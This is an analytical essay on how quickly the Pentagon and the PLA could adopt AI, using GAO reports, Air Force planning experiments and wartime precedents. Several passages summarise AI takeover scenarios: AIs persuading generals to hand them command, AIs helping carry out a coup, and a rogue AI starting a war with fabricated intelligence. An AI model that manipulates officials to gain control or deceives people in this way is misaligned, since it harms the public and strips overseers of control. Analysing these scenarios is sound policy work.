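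Smarter software would help most with incompatible data formats. GAO says full command and control over a contested battlefield would require linking hundreds of critical systems. The services wrote separate requirements for these systems, and contractors often used proprietary designs. An AI that could see how two systems format their messages could write a translator very quickly. But it might not be allowed to see the formats, because a company can keep its interface closed, and the government may need to negotiate or pay for the right to connect. Several officials also told GAO they worried about becoming dependent on one supplier's AI software.

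Classification would be harder to fix with software. Data on the location of friendly and enemy forces tends to be highly secret, and different levels of secrecy can require different networks. AI could find documents with unnecessarily strict labels, or remove sensitive details from a report so that more people could read it, but somebody would still have to approve the new label. The services can classify their own data but lack the authority to arrange the necessary transfers between levels, and officials told GAO that this contributes to some of the largest delays in sharing. The defense secretary could change many of these rules quickly, but intelligence agencies have their own rules and often do not give the wider Pentagon their data at all.

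Old radios and other network equipment have to be physically replaced. The Army began fielding its previous battlefield network in 2004, and III Armored Corps only started exchanging it for NGC2 equipment in September 2026. Lawrence (2026) explains in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that the corps received only two of the four layers at that point. Soldiers hand in the old equipment at set locations and train on the new. Better software can route messages around a jammed link and send the most urgent ones first, which would make old equipment more useful, but a vehicle without a data link still needs to have one installed.

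Radio signals can reveal a unit's position even when the radio works perfectly. In Ukraine, drones and other weapons have found units within minutes from small signals. An AI commander that asked every unit for constant updates would help the enemy find them. It might do better to ask for updates rarely and guess more, but it would then have less of the information advantage it has in the scenarios.

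Separate budgets are mainly a political problem. When money is short, each service has reason to pay for its own systems before shared ones. GAO lists data-sharing projects at eight combatant commands, but it was unclear how much they contributed to CJADC2. An AI could easily find duplicate projects in the accounts, but the people running those projects would still defend them. CJADC2's leaders told GAO that several of the biggest problems were beyond their purview, so fixing them would take action by someone with power over the services' money, not just a smarter coordinating team.

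Allied access depends on other governments. Even if the United States has data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, those two countries cannot join the same network without an agreement with each other. American rules also restrict access. One database that is critical to cooperation between the United States, Britain and Australia is labeled off-limits to all foreigners. AI could translate between allies' formats and help draft the agreements, but governments would still have to sign them.

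### The Air Force's experiments with AI planners

Planning has moved much faster than the networks. In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, to see whether AI could help crews manage a battle. In the first, crews worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with AI prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*. In the second, six companies and a military team watched crews at work and had two weeks to build tools for choosing the best weapon against a target. The third required more complete plans, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft.

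| Experiment | Human crews | AI tools | How many options were usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Baseline with existing tools | About 7 times faster | AI made no more mistakes than crews |
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 70 percent for one AI tool |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97 percent for the best AI tool, 48 percent for crews |

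Accounts of DASH-2's accuracy differ. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes a general saying that some of the AI's options were not viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as the crews, and that one adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to over 90 percent. The accounts could both be right, because the crews also made mistakes.

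Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 of the 300 would be bad. Checking all 300 at ten seconds each would take staff 50 minutes, three times as long as the crews needed to write three options themselves. In practice, the software would rank the options and staff would look at the first few, so the time saved depends heavily on how good the ranking is.

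The AI tools beat the human crews in DASH-3 under conditions that favoured the tools. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the Air Force deliberately gave crews unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The comparison also sets the best tool's 97 percent against 48 percent for human crews generally. The company behind that tool had corrected spreadsheets in the briefing data beforehand and translated the written parts into a form its software could use. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, adds that people had to enter weather effects such as airfield closures into the simulation by hand.

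Later models could probably clean the data themselves and make fewer errors, so these results understate what AI planners can do now. But DASH-3 used only unclassified stand-in data. The colonel in charge said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and certifying new software for the real networks might take months. Producing options is also just one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan.

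By May 2026 the Air Force was linking several steps. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes an experiment in which separate tools identified objects, matched weapons or other capabilities to them and proposed courses of action. One captain said a task that used to take the team 50 minutes to an hour now left time for five or more others. This saves a lot of planning time, but in a war the orders would still have to travel over the networks that units have.

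### Could an AI connect itself?

The scenarios mostly assume that a government can connect an AI to its forces and let it run them. This is fairly plausible at headquarters, where an AI with access to Maven could read much of what the staff read, plan operations and draft orders for people to send through the usual channels. Setting this up might take months rather than years. Zweibelson's scenario goes much further, with every American defence system handed over in one day.

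The best argument for the faster version is that a superhuman AI could write the missing interfaces itself. The May 2026 experiment gives this some support. The Air Force Research Laboratory built an "orchestrator", software that let tools from different companies exchange data. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that government ownership of the orchestrator made the tools much easier to integrate. If human programmers can do this for several new tools, an AI could plausibly do it for hundreds. The evidence is limited, however, because companies had built these tools for the experiment, which took place on an unclassified network.

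A destroyer's missile system would be a harder test. The AI would first need the technical documents or a copy of the software, which the contractor might control. It could then write the interface in hours and test it on a simulated ship. The Navy would also want to test the interface on real equipment, since a mistake could launch a missile or stop one from launching. Security staff would have to approve it, and crews would have to install it ship by ship.

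Security approval would be difficult even for an AI that wrote excellent code. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reports that an internal Army memo from September 2025 described the NGC2 prototype as "very high risk" because an enemy was likely to gain lasting, undetected access. Anduril replied that it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. By July 2026 the Army was scanning software continuously, and during testing its monitoring tools automatically isolated an application that behaved suspiciously. Automation can therefore speed up some security checks. But an AI connected to every weapon would be a far more valuable target than any single application, so a sensible official would ask for stronger evidence that it was secure before approving it.

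An AI could avoid some of this work by using the existing software as the analysts do. With an account on each system, copies of it could read the screens, retype the data and enter orders. This would be clumsy but much faster than having people do it, and it might be the quickest way to connect an AI to old headquarters systems. It wouldn't solve the problem of moving data between classification levels or help with equipment that has no connection.

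Newly built drones and robots would be the easiest to connect, because an AI could design them all to use one format from the start. The robot armies in AI 2027 could therefore be much better connected than today's forces. In mid-2028, however, the existing forces would still have a mixture of old and new equipment. Even with authority to fire, an AI would have to reach many units through human staff and decades-old radios, though it could probably command some newly equipped units directly.

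## Fast adoption in wartime: the atomic bomb, mine-resistant vehicles and Ukraine's drones

Connecting old equipment to new networks is slow in peacetime, but armed forces at war have sometimes adopted new equipment much faster. Three cases give the scenarios their best historical support: the American atomic bomb, the mine-resistant trucks the Pentagon bought for Iraq and Afghanistan, and Ukraine's drones.

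### The atomic bomb and the aircraft that carried it

In August 1942, the US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District to build an atomic bomb, and General Leslie Groves took charge the next month. The first nuclear test was on 16 July 1945. An American B-29 dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima 21 days later.

The interval was only three weeks because the Army had begun preparing to deliver the bomb long before it had one. According to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, Groves made General Henry Arnold, the head of the air forces, responsible for modifying an aircraft and testing how the bomb would fall. Most of the scientists' work was still theoretical at that point.

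In December 1943 Arnold's headquarters ordered modifications to a single B-29, according to the National WWII Museum's *Delivering the Atomic Bombs*. Engineers rebuilt the middle of the aircraft to hold a plutonium bomb 17 feet long. Scientists abandoned that bomb design in mid-1944, so the engineers had to change the aircraft back to carry the shorter bombs that worked. A factory in Omaha began building 17 copies in August 1944, and later built 20 more with better engines and faster bomb-bay doors.

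Crew training also started early. A Department of Defense history reports that Groves and Arnold agreed in March 1944 to create a self-sufficient bombing unit. The unit, the 509th Composite Group, formed in December. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *509th Composite Group* reports that it practised with "pumpkin bombs" shaped like the real weapon, and that the results helped engineers make final changes to the aircraft. Crews also had to master a steep diving turn that would take them ten miles from the explosion. A Hill Air Force Base history says the group reached its Pacific base in June 1945, before the first nuclear test.

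The attack might have come about a year later if the Army had waited for the bomb test before starting on the aircraft, since about a year passed between the first 17 production aircraft and Hiroshima. A rushed effort might have taken less time, because the crews were partly waiting for the bomb. But the delay would have been years if the Army had also lacked the B-29, which it had requested in January 1940. The B-29 programme cost $3 billion, compared with $2 billion for the bomb, although most B-29s carried ordinary bombs.

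Only 15 of the modified bombers went to the Pacific base, and the rest of the armed forces did not have to change how they fought. When the Army tried to reorganise for nuclear war in the 1950s, it formed the battle groups that Plummer describes as a failure.

### Mine-resistant vehicles

On 17 February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq asked for 1,169 mine-resistant, ambush-protected (MRAP) vehicles, whose V-shaped hulls deflect explosions from below. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) found that Marines were four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in an MRAP than in an armoured Humvee. It also found that the Pentagon had known about both the danger and suitable vehicles before the insurgency began in 2003.

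The Marine Corps nevertheless stopped processing the request in August 2005. Its commandant had just decided to replace the Humvees in Iraq with a better-armoured version already in production, and officials treated this as the solution. According to 6abc's *Study* (2008), an internal Marine study attributed the delay to "gross mismanagement" and reported that officials saw the million-dollar trucks as a threat to other vehicle programmes.

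Commanders asked for mine-resistant vehicles again in May and July 2006. The first contract, for an initial 144 vehicles, came that November (Sullivan 2009, *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles*, GAO testimony to Congress). Robert Gates, the new defense secretary, read about the vehicles' success and was surprised to find that bureaucracy had held up earlier attempts to buy more, according to Defense News (2016). On 2 May 2007, 26 months after the first request, he made the vehicles the Pentagon's top acquisition priority.

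After that, production rose very quickly. Gates gave the programme a DX rating. The Army waived limits on foreign armour steel, and the Pentagon paid to expand steel and tyre production. It ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing had begun. Some manufacturers bought steel with their own money before they had orders.

| Date | MRAP vehicles |
|---|---|
| February 2007 | 10 produced that month |
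| December 2007 | 1,187 produced that month, against a target of 1,280 |
| March 2008 | 6,935 produced in total |
| July 2009 | 16,204 produced in total, 13,848 of them fielded in the two war zones |
| February 2012 | About 27,740 bought in total |

The December figure comes from Inside Defense, the last figure from the MRAP program's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Program Overview* (2012), and the others from Sullivan. The program overview puts total funding at about $47.3 billion. Most of the early money came from supplemental appropriations, outside the normal budget. Annual funding rose from $5.4 billion in fiscal 2007 to $16.8 billion in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*.

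The rush to buy mine-resistant vehicles caused problems later. Buying from several companies at once produced more than 50 variants, with different parts and maintenance procedures, so the programme had to set up a centre to train mechanics on several makes. Many of the trucks were too heavy for Afghan roads and sat unused, and the Pentagon bought a lighter version. Insurgents then built bigger bombs, so the lighter version needed more armour. By the time production ended in 2012, the services planned to store most of the fleet and sell as many vehicles as they could to allies, according to *Pentagon shuts MRAP production line* (2012).

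Still, the programme succeeded, and Sullivan thinks others could copy its simple requirements, proven technology and competition between suppliers. But not every programme could have a DX rating or nearly unlimited money.

### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine had been at war with Russia since 2014, but its state arms industry produced few new weapons until the full-scale invasion of February 2022 forced a change. CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, based on more than 50 interviews, reports that under the old system the army could not officially buy first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer through the drone's camera, because the military's catalogue had no name for them. Volunteers raised money and bought them instead.

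In 2023 Ukraine's government created a separate budget for drones, with simpler rules. By 2025 this kind of buying made up nearly a third of its spending on weapons and military equipment. Almost 700 military units could buy directly from an approved list. Companies paid for their own prototypes, and soldiers with combat experience helped decide which to approve. Some drones never got past the prototype stage because their makers kept changing them, sometimes monthly, to counter Russian defences. CSIS cites field research that found it could take two months to get from a need at the front to a mass-produced drone.

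In late 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced a plan to build about a million drones. Estimates of current production are much higher, though they differ:

- CEPA's *The Future of War Is Here*, from a Washington think tank, gives 7 million drones for 2026, up from 4 million in 2025.
- Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimates 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone this year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*.
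- Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine makes 10 million a year and wants to reach 20 million, as Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*.

Purchases have also grown. Powers (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* that the defense ministry's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. Larger, long-range drones are scarcer. Ukraine makes about 300 a day and plans to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

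Unlike the bomb and the trucks, drones have changed how whole armies fight. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, as saying that they account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes. Fedorov promotes drones, so the figure may be too high, but Firsov reports that Russian assault groups have shrunk from 30 to 50 soldiers to between two and four, which would be hard to explain without drones. Ukraine has also connected its sensors and weapons through a network called Delta. The US Army secretary told senators in May 2026 that the American military had not yet done this, according to the US Army War College's *Ukraine's War Effort in Mid-2026*.

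Ukraine therefore got most of the way to integrating drones in about four years of constant combat. Russia adapted too, and according to Ukrainian intelligence it planned to build 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026.

### The Army War College's comparison

*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article published by the Army War College, compares how Western countries, Russia and China buy military AI. It concludes that the United States is behind in adapting its institutions, not in technology. Western programmes take 5 to 10 years, while adversaries adapt in 6 to 18 months. The main Russian example is the Lancet, a $30,000 to $35,000 attack drone whose makers can respond to operators' complaints within weeks.

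Those two intervals measure different things, because changing an existing drone is much easier than starting a new programme. Ruzic also wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by their cost per target destroyed. That could be useful, but the article's comparison includes only the price of the attack drone, not that of the reconnaissance aircraft that finds its targets.

Ruzic treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system that other countries cannot reproduce in peacetime. The public and regulators accept its risks because the country's survival is at stake. The United States could still copy parts of it, such as placing engineers with combat units and paying companies for battlefield results. Ruzic's five reforms include testing weapons with allies at war and making fast-track procurement permanent. Ruzic offers Replicator as a model for this procurement, although it missed its target by a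 wide margin. CSIS is more optimistic about copying Ukraine, and recommends a separate American drone budget that units could spend themselves.

### What made them fast

| Condition | Atomic bomb | MRAP vehicles | Ukraine's drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised emergency | Fear of a German bomb | Deaths from roadside bombs | Invasion |
| Accountable leader | Groves | Gates | Commanders of individual units |
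| Money outside the normal cycle | Secret wartime funding | Supplemental appropriations | Separate budget, donations, local funds |
| Tolerance of waste | A bomber rebuilt for a failed design | Thousands of trucks ordered before operational tests | Drones bought before they were finished |
| Narrow task | Drop a very large bomb | Protect crews from blasts | Find and hit targets |

Ukraine is a partial exception on leadership because it spread authority across hundreds of units. In all three cases, somebody who wanted the equipment could pay for it without every rival office's agreement.

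For superhuman AI, leadership and money would be the easiest conditions to meet. A president could appoint another Groves in a day, and a frightened Congress could quickly fund the work. Waste would be harder to tolerate, because the Pentagon could stop using an unsuitable truck, but a serious mistake by an AI commander might start or lose a war. The condition of a narrow task fits a hacking unit or a few smuggled drones, but it is a poor fit for an AI that runs the armed forces.

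Recognising the emergency may be the hardest condition to meet. The Pentagon could see that roadside bombs were killing troops, yet it took more than two years to act, partly because it already had an improved Humvee. Officials who already have a fairly good AI model on their networks could make the same mistake. The evidence that a much better model matters might also be known only inside a company, as is mostly the case in AI 2027 when Agent-2 is new.

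A government that recognised the danger late would lose most of the benefit of preparing in parallel. In AI 2027, defence officials see Agent-2 in February 2027, ten months before superintelligence. In that time they could choose a unit, have it practise with weaker models and get the software approved for classified networks. But Arnold's engineers knew they were preparing to drop a heavy bomb from an aircraft, while officers preparing for superintelligence wouldn't know whether its first useful weapon would be a computer virus, a drone or a missile interceptor. If they waited until superintelligence arrived to form a unit, it would take nearly eight months to use the weapon, even at the 509th's pace.

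### Why the precedents support the scenarios

In AI 2027's race ending, new weapons are in the field 6 to 18 months after the generals decide to speed up deployment. Without AI, Gates's order led to more than 1,000 mine-resistant trucks a month within eight months, and nearly 14,000 had been fielded after 26 months. If AI managers made everything five times faster, as AI 2027 assumes for factory conversion, those 26 months would shrink to about five.

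Ukraine's experience makes even the scenario's quantities seem less far-fetched. While under attack, Ukraine reached ten million drones a year, or about 830,000 a month, which is close to the million robots a month in AI 2027. Most of these drones are far simpler than a robot that can work in a factory, but a large number of simple weapons might be enough.

Much of the MRAP delay also came before anyone with enough power decided to act. A persuasive AI with access to the casualty records could have argued for the trucks in 2005. If Marine leaders had listened, troops might have had them two years sooner.

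The history of the atomic bomb supports the scenarios in which AI wins without the regular armed forces. In a memoir passage quoted in Isegoria's *It took years, if not decades and centuries, after their first use* (2025), Groves points out that aircraft, tanks and submarines took years to transform warfare after their first use, while the bomb took "only a few hours". It needed one small, secret unit, similar to those Aschenbrenner imagines operating drone swarms.

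### Why they may not

The trucks and the first drones already existed when the crash programmes began. Sullivan thinks this was the biggest difference between the MRAP and more typical programmes. AI 2027's weapons still have to be designed when superintelligence arrives. The atomic bomb also had to be invented, which took three years with almost unlimited support. Most of its budget went on plants to make uranium and plutonium, so better scientists alone could not have eliminated all of that time.

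Crash programmes also work by taking priority over other programmes. As Sullivan told Congress, "Not every program can be a highest priority". In AI 2027 the United States builds robots, drones, missiles and interceptors at the same time, and these would compete for many of the same parts and engineers. Robot factories would eventually ease the shortage, but only after they were built.

Ukraine's short development cycles depend on having an enemy to learn from. A drone maker finds out within days whether a new antenna works under Russian jamming. The United States and China are at peace in AI 2027, so their AIs would have to learn from simulations and exercises. Better simulations would help, but they would have to predict how an opponent would behave when it is also using superhuman AI to invent new weapons.

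Fast adoption doesn't guarantee a decisive advantage. Insurgents responded to the MRAP with bigger bombs, and Russia responded to Ukraine's drones with millions of its own. The atomic bomb was decisive partly because Japan had nothing comparable, whereas in AI 2027, DeepCent is only a few months behind OpenBrain.

These cases differ most from the scenarios in that people stayed in command. People chose the targets for the atomic bombs, drove the mine-resistant vehicles and still fly most of Ukraine's drones. No government in these cases let a machine make its generals' decisions, even in a war for national survival.

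## How fast the People's Liberation Army can adopt AI

In an arms race, slow adoption of AI by the Pentagon would matter less if the Chinese military were just as slow. The scenarios contain a good deal about China's AI companies but very little about how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, would use those companies' models.

### What the scenarios assume

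AI 2027 follows China's AI industry closely. In mid-2026 the country's leader starts to nationalise AI research, and over 80 percent of new AI chips go to a protected site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain. The race ending covers the PLA in one sentence, which comes after Agent-5 persuades the American generals in mid-2028: "In Beijing, the Chinese AIs are making the same argument." By 2029 both countries have new weapons. The story has no Chinese equivalent of the Pentagon's slow contract of 2026 and does not show a Chinese general being persuaded.

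Events in the story make this symmetry hard to believe. In November 2027, Chinese safety researchers show their leader evidence that the AIs may not share their makers' goals. The evidence scares him enough that he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. About seven months later, his own AIs argue for a larger military role, and the build-up that follows implies that he agrees. America's refusal to pause gives him a motive to agree, but nothing has happened to make the AIs look safer.

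Other authors say little more about how fast the PLA can adopt AI. Situational Awareness warns that China "isn't at all out of the game yet", but it is referring to the race to build AGI. "Arms race", by the Centre for Future Generations, at least includes some delay, as Beijing hesitates to use stolen American models and only later automates much of its command structure. In Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), a rogue AI uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers. An AI can deceive an army that has never adopted it, so this scenario doesn't need to address the speed of adoption.

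### "Intelligentized" warfare and its deadlines

Chinese leaders describe military modernisation as a move from mechanisation (advanced machinery) to informatisation (networks and data) to intelligentisation (using AI and similar technologies to analyse the data and decide faster). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the PLA is now working on the last two together.

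In an "intelligentized" attack on a carrier group, for example, software might combine satellite, radar and radio data, identify the ship whose loss would most disrupt the group's communications, and suggest which missiles to fire. The PLA calls this approach multi-domain precision warfare. It resembles what the Pentagon wants from Maven and CJADC2, but puts more emphasis on finding the weak points in an enemy's whole system.

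The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) lists three public deadlines that China has set for the PLA. By 2027 the PLA should speed up mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation together. By 2035 it should "basically complete" its modernisation, and by 2049 it should be a "world-class" force. China keeps the detailed requirements for 2027 secret, but the Pentagon thinks Beijing expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of that year. In AI 2027's race ending, superintelligence arrives that December. By then the PLA would have spent eight years preparing for a war commanded by human officers.

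The PLA has changed its doctrine slowly. It issued one generation of operational doctrine in 1999 and the next in November 2020, and Chinese military leaders blamed the 21-year gap for holding back joint operations. The 2020 document is still labelled a trial version. Dozens of more specific texts have to follow it, and the PLA cannot easily revise one generation of doctrine before it issues the next. In its account of 2024, the Department of Defense describes the PLA's theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare as still in development.

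Organisation can change much faster. In April 2024 Beijing dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had handled space, cyber and information warfare since 2016. An Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and a new Information Support Force replaced it, and all three report directly to the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA. The Cyberspace Force carries out cyberattacks and electronic warfare, while the Information Support Force runs the networks that any AI commander would depend on. The Chinese leadership could make this change by order, whereas the Pentagon needs a law, or at least a workaround, to create its Autonomous Warfare Command. But the Strategic Support Force lasted only eight years, so it may not have worked very well. The Information Support Force will be about four years old when the generals in AI 2027 hand over to AI.

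### Civilian suppliers and short contracts

Much of China's best AI comes from companies and universities outside the traditional arms industry. Military-civil fusion is the Communist Party's policy for putting their work to military use. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and put himself in charge of its main committee in 2017. It works through ordinary contracts, research grants, state laboratories, industrial parks, and conferences where officers meet suppliers.

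McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied who wins the PLA's AI-related contracts in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. They examined 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. They identified 1,560 winning organisations, 338 of which won more than once. The PLA can evidently reach a wide range of suppliers, but it is less clear that it keeps them. Nearly four in five appear only once, though two years is a short time to win a second contract.

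For *Wish List*, Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 public PLA requests for AI-related goods and services from the same two years, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset by hand. Most requests had small budgets, and many had timelines of three to six months. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to find American ships and submarines, predict unrest from news and social media, or make and detect deepfakes.

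These short timelines are the best evidence that the PLA can adopt AI quickly. Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure* summarises an article by the same researchers, who describe "fast-paced and relatively inexpensive experimentation" that the Pentagon's buying system cannot match. But the comparison is fair only for prototypes, because none of the 9,000 requests was for a major weapon. The Pentagon's Project Maven also got its first algorithms to analysts within about seven months, but it took years more to become useful in a war.

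The sample also leaves out everything classified, and the study did not count requests by type because many were too vague to sort. The original documents are no longer online, and the study does not cite them individually, so outsiders would struggle to check its findings. The main limitation is that a request shows what somebody in the PLA wanted, but not what arrived or whether a unit used it.

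### Chinese language models in military use

More recent evidence on language models comes from a report that two committees of the US House of Representatives published in November 2026, based partly on Chinese procurement records. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a summary on ChinaTechNews, the PLA has used DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training and has sought servers to run such models for a command system. It has also explored running Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated internal networks to write software and build agents. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit repeatedly visited the headquarters of Zhipu, another leading developer, most recently in August.

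The committees' chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese models, so they had a reason to stress military links. The uses they describe are still believable and fairly ordinary, and include medical recordkeeping as well as "intelligent attack". Running a model on an isolated network counts as fielding it, but the records do not show how many people use it.

The PLA has one advantage over the Pentagon in adopting AI. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so a military unit can download one and run it on its own servers without negotiating terms of use. That makes a dispute like the Pentagon's over Claude, which took seven months to work through, much less likely. American models may also help the PLA. Baptista (2026) reports in the Reuters article *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers have used OpenAI's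 and Anthropic's models to train AI for defence.

### Advantages in money and manufacturing

China could probably build large numbers of new machines more easily than the United States. A Washington consultancy calculated that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Such comparisons depend heavily on how one converts Chinese prices and estimates hidden spending. The case for a Chinese advantage doesn't require an exact figure, though, because American drone makers already rely on Chinese batteries and rare earths, and Chinese shipyards and factories produce ships, aircraft and tanks quickly.

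The Chinese government can also draw on civilian industry in a crisis. Ha (2026), in the Institute for the Study of War's *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*, judges that China is probably getting better at mobilising civilian resources for military use. AI 2027's special economic zones would depart less from normal practice in China than in America. Beijing would also have no equivalent of a stopgap budget that bars new programmes.

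Central direction doesn't remove engineering delays, however. Two Chinese companies flew prototypes of new fighters in December 2024, and the Pentagon expects such aircraft to be operational by 2035. That would be about ten years from first flight to service, even without delays from a legislature like the US Congress. China also planned to start a reactor in 2023 that could make weapons-grade plutonium, but the Pentagon wrote in its 2025 report that the reactor was probably still in testing.

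### Commissars, purges and false records

In the CSIS study *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) examined the PLA's weaknesses because they thought other analysts dwelt on its strengths. They interviewed operators from the United States, Taiwan, Japan and other countries who had encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air or on land. Their sources are therefore all on one side, though many had seen the PLA operate first-hand.

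PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, who represents the party. Jones and colleagues think this arrangement risks confusion in combat and discourages quick responses. If an AI planner proposes a strike in eight seconds and both officers then have to agree on it, most of the time saved could disappear. The party could let one of them decide alone, but it uses commissars to avoid having to trust commanders.

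They also expect the PLA to have trouble with dynamic targeting, which means finding and hitting unplanned targets. Maven speeds up this work. AI might help the PLA more than it helps the Americans, since the PLA has more room to improve. But the American corps that made Maven useful had staff who already knew the job and could tell engineers when the software was wrong.

Purges have removed many of the people who would have to lead the adoption of AI. Of the 42 military members whom the party chose for its Central Committee in October 2022, at least eight had lost their posts or were under investigation by early 2025, according to the Department of Defense. Investigators have removed senior leaders in every theatre command. Officers who have seen their superiors removed have good reason to avoid risky experiments. The department also thinks the campaign could eventually produce a better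 military, and it might remove some of the people who would have blocked new ways of fighting. Jones and colleagues are less hopeful, and doubt that the replacements got their jobs through skill in combat.

Corruption damages data as well as equipment. Jones and colleagues mention falsified training certificates, invented maintenance records and false proficiency reports. In March 2024 He Weidong, then one of the PLA's two most senior officers, publicly criticised false reports to the high command. A year later the authorities reportedly detained him. An AI that planned a campaign from such records might send a brigade that lacked most of its reported strength. It could catch some of the fraud, for example by comparing fuel use with claimed training hours, but people who falsify records would have a strong incentive to deny it access to the original records.

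Chinese experts name some of the same problems. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of these writers thought the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI. They worried about networks that might fail in a major war, poor sensors, badly managed data and weak testing standards. They had no reason to flatter a foreign rival, though some may have exaggerated the gap to win funding. The articles also predate the best language models, so they are a poor guide to China's AI today, but they may still be a good guide to its military networks and test ranges.

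China's shortage of advanced chips may matter less than people often assume, because answering questions for a headquarters takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model. But in AI 2027, DeepCent is using almost all of China's AI computing power by August 2027. The PLA would have to compete with the research effort for chips, and any it took would slow China's attempt to catch up with OpenBrain.

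Finally, the PLA has not fought a war for decades, and has never fought one with its current weapons and organisation. The American carrier force and Ukraine's drone units worked out how to use new equipment mainly by fighting. In peacetime the PLA relies on exercises, including drills in which specially trained units imitate American forces. AI could make these drills more realistic, but the PLA would still be learning about American forces second-hand.

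All this suggests that the PLA would be quicker than the Pentagon to try out software and to field large numbers of simple machines, but slower to get its services to fight together in a new way. The evidence that it would be slower is weaker, partly because exercises around Taiwan in 2024 showed better joint command than those in 2023. Stokes (2024) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that secrecy makes Chinese military AI especially hard to analyse. Nobody outside China has measured how long the PLA takes to adopt AI, as one can for the Pentagon's Maven.

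### Whether a one-party army would delegate more readily

A government that distrusts its officers might prefer to rely on AI. Probasco and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this view. They found that AI decision-support systems are particularly important to the PLA because it sees them as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. A commander in Beijing who doubts that a colonel can plan an attack would find software that plans it attractive. The software also has no career interests or personal ties to the arms industry. Given this distrust of officers, the scenarios in which China hands over command to AI within months make some sense.

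Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote that study, argues in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised decision-making may prevent it from benefiting much from such systems. An officer who must refer every important choice upwards gains little from seeing ten good options in a few seconds. This is compatible with the earlier study's position, since an army can badly want a tool that it is poorly organised to use.

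Other evidence also suggests that China is cautious about military AI. CSET's *Key Takeaways China's Military AI Roadblocks* notes that many of the Chinese experts wanted trustworthy AI in military systems, contrary to what some Americans expect of China. Beijing has also affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A public promise is easy to make, and the high command does not have to follow the experts' journal articles, but neither suggests that the PLA is rushing to remove people from decisions.

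The disagreement partly comes from treating the party and the army as a single decision-maker. Xi could increase his power over the army by taking decisions away from colonels and giving them to an AI that his own office controls. Letting an AI direct the whole army would be much riskier for him, because the party's survival depends on the army's obedience. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, for example, the AIs eventually help to carry out a coup in China. A leader who purges generals on suspicion of disloyalty would presumably want strong proof before he trusted a system that neither he nor his commissars could understand.

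China would most likely delegate to AI more readily at low levels of command than at the top. It might let drone swarms choose their own targets fairly early, while a handful of people kept the authority to start or widen a war. The Chinese military could still be fast and dangerous under this division. But AI 2027's outcome, in which the AIs on both sides can settle the arms race between themselves, would also require China's leaders to accept nearly all of their AI's advice.

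### What a difference in speed would do to a short lead

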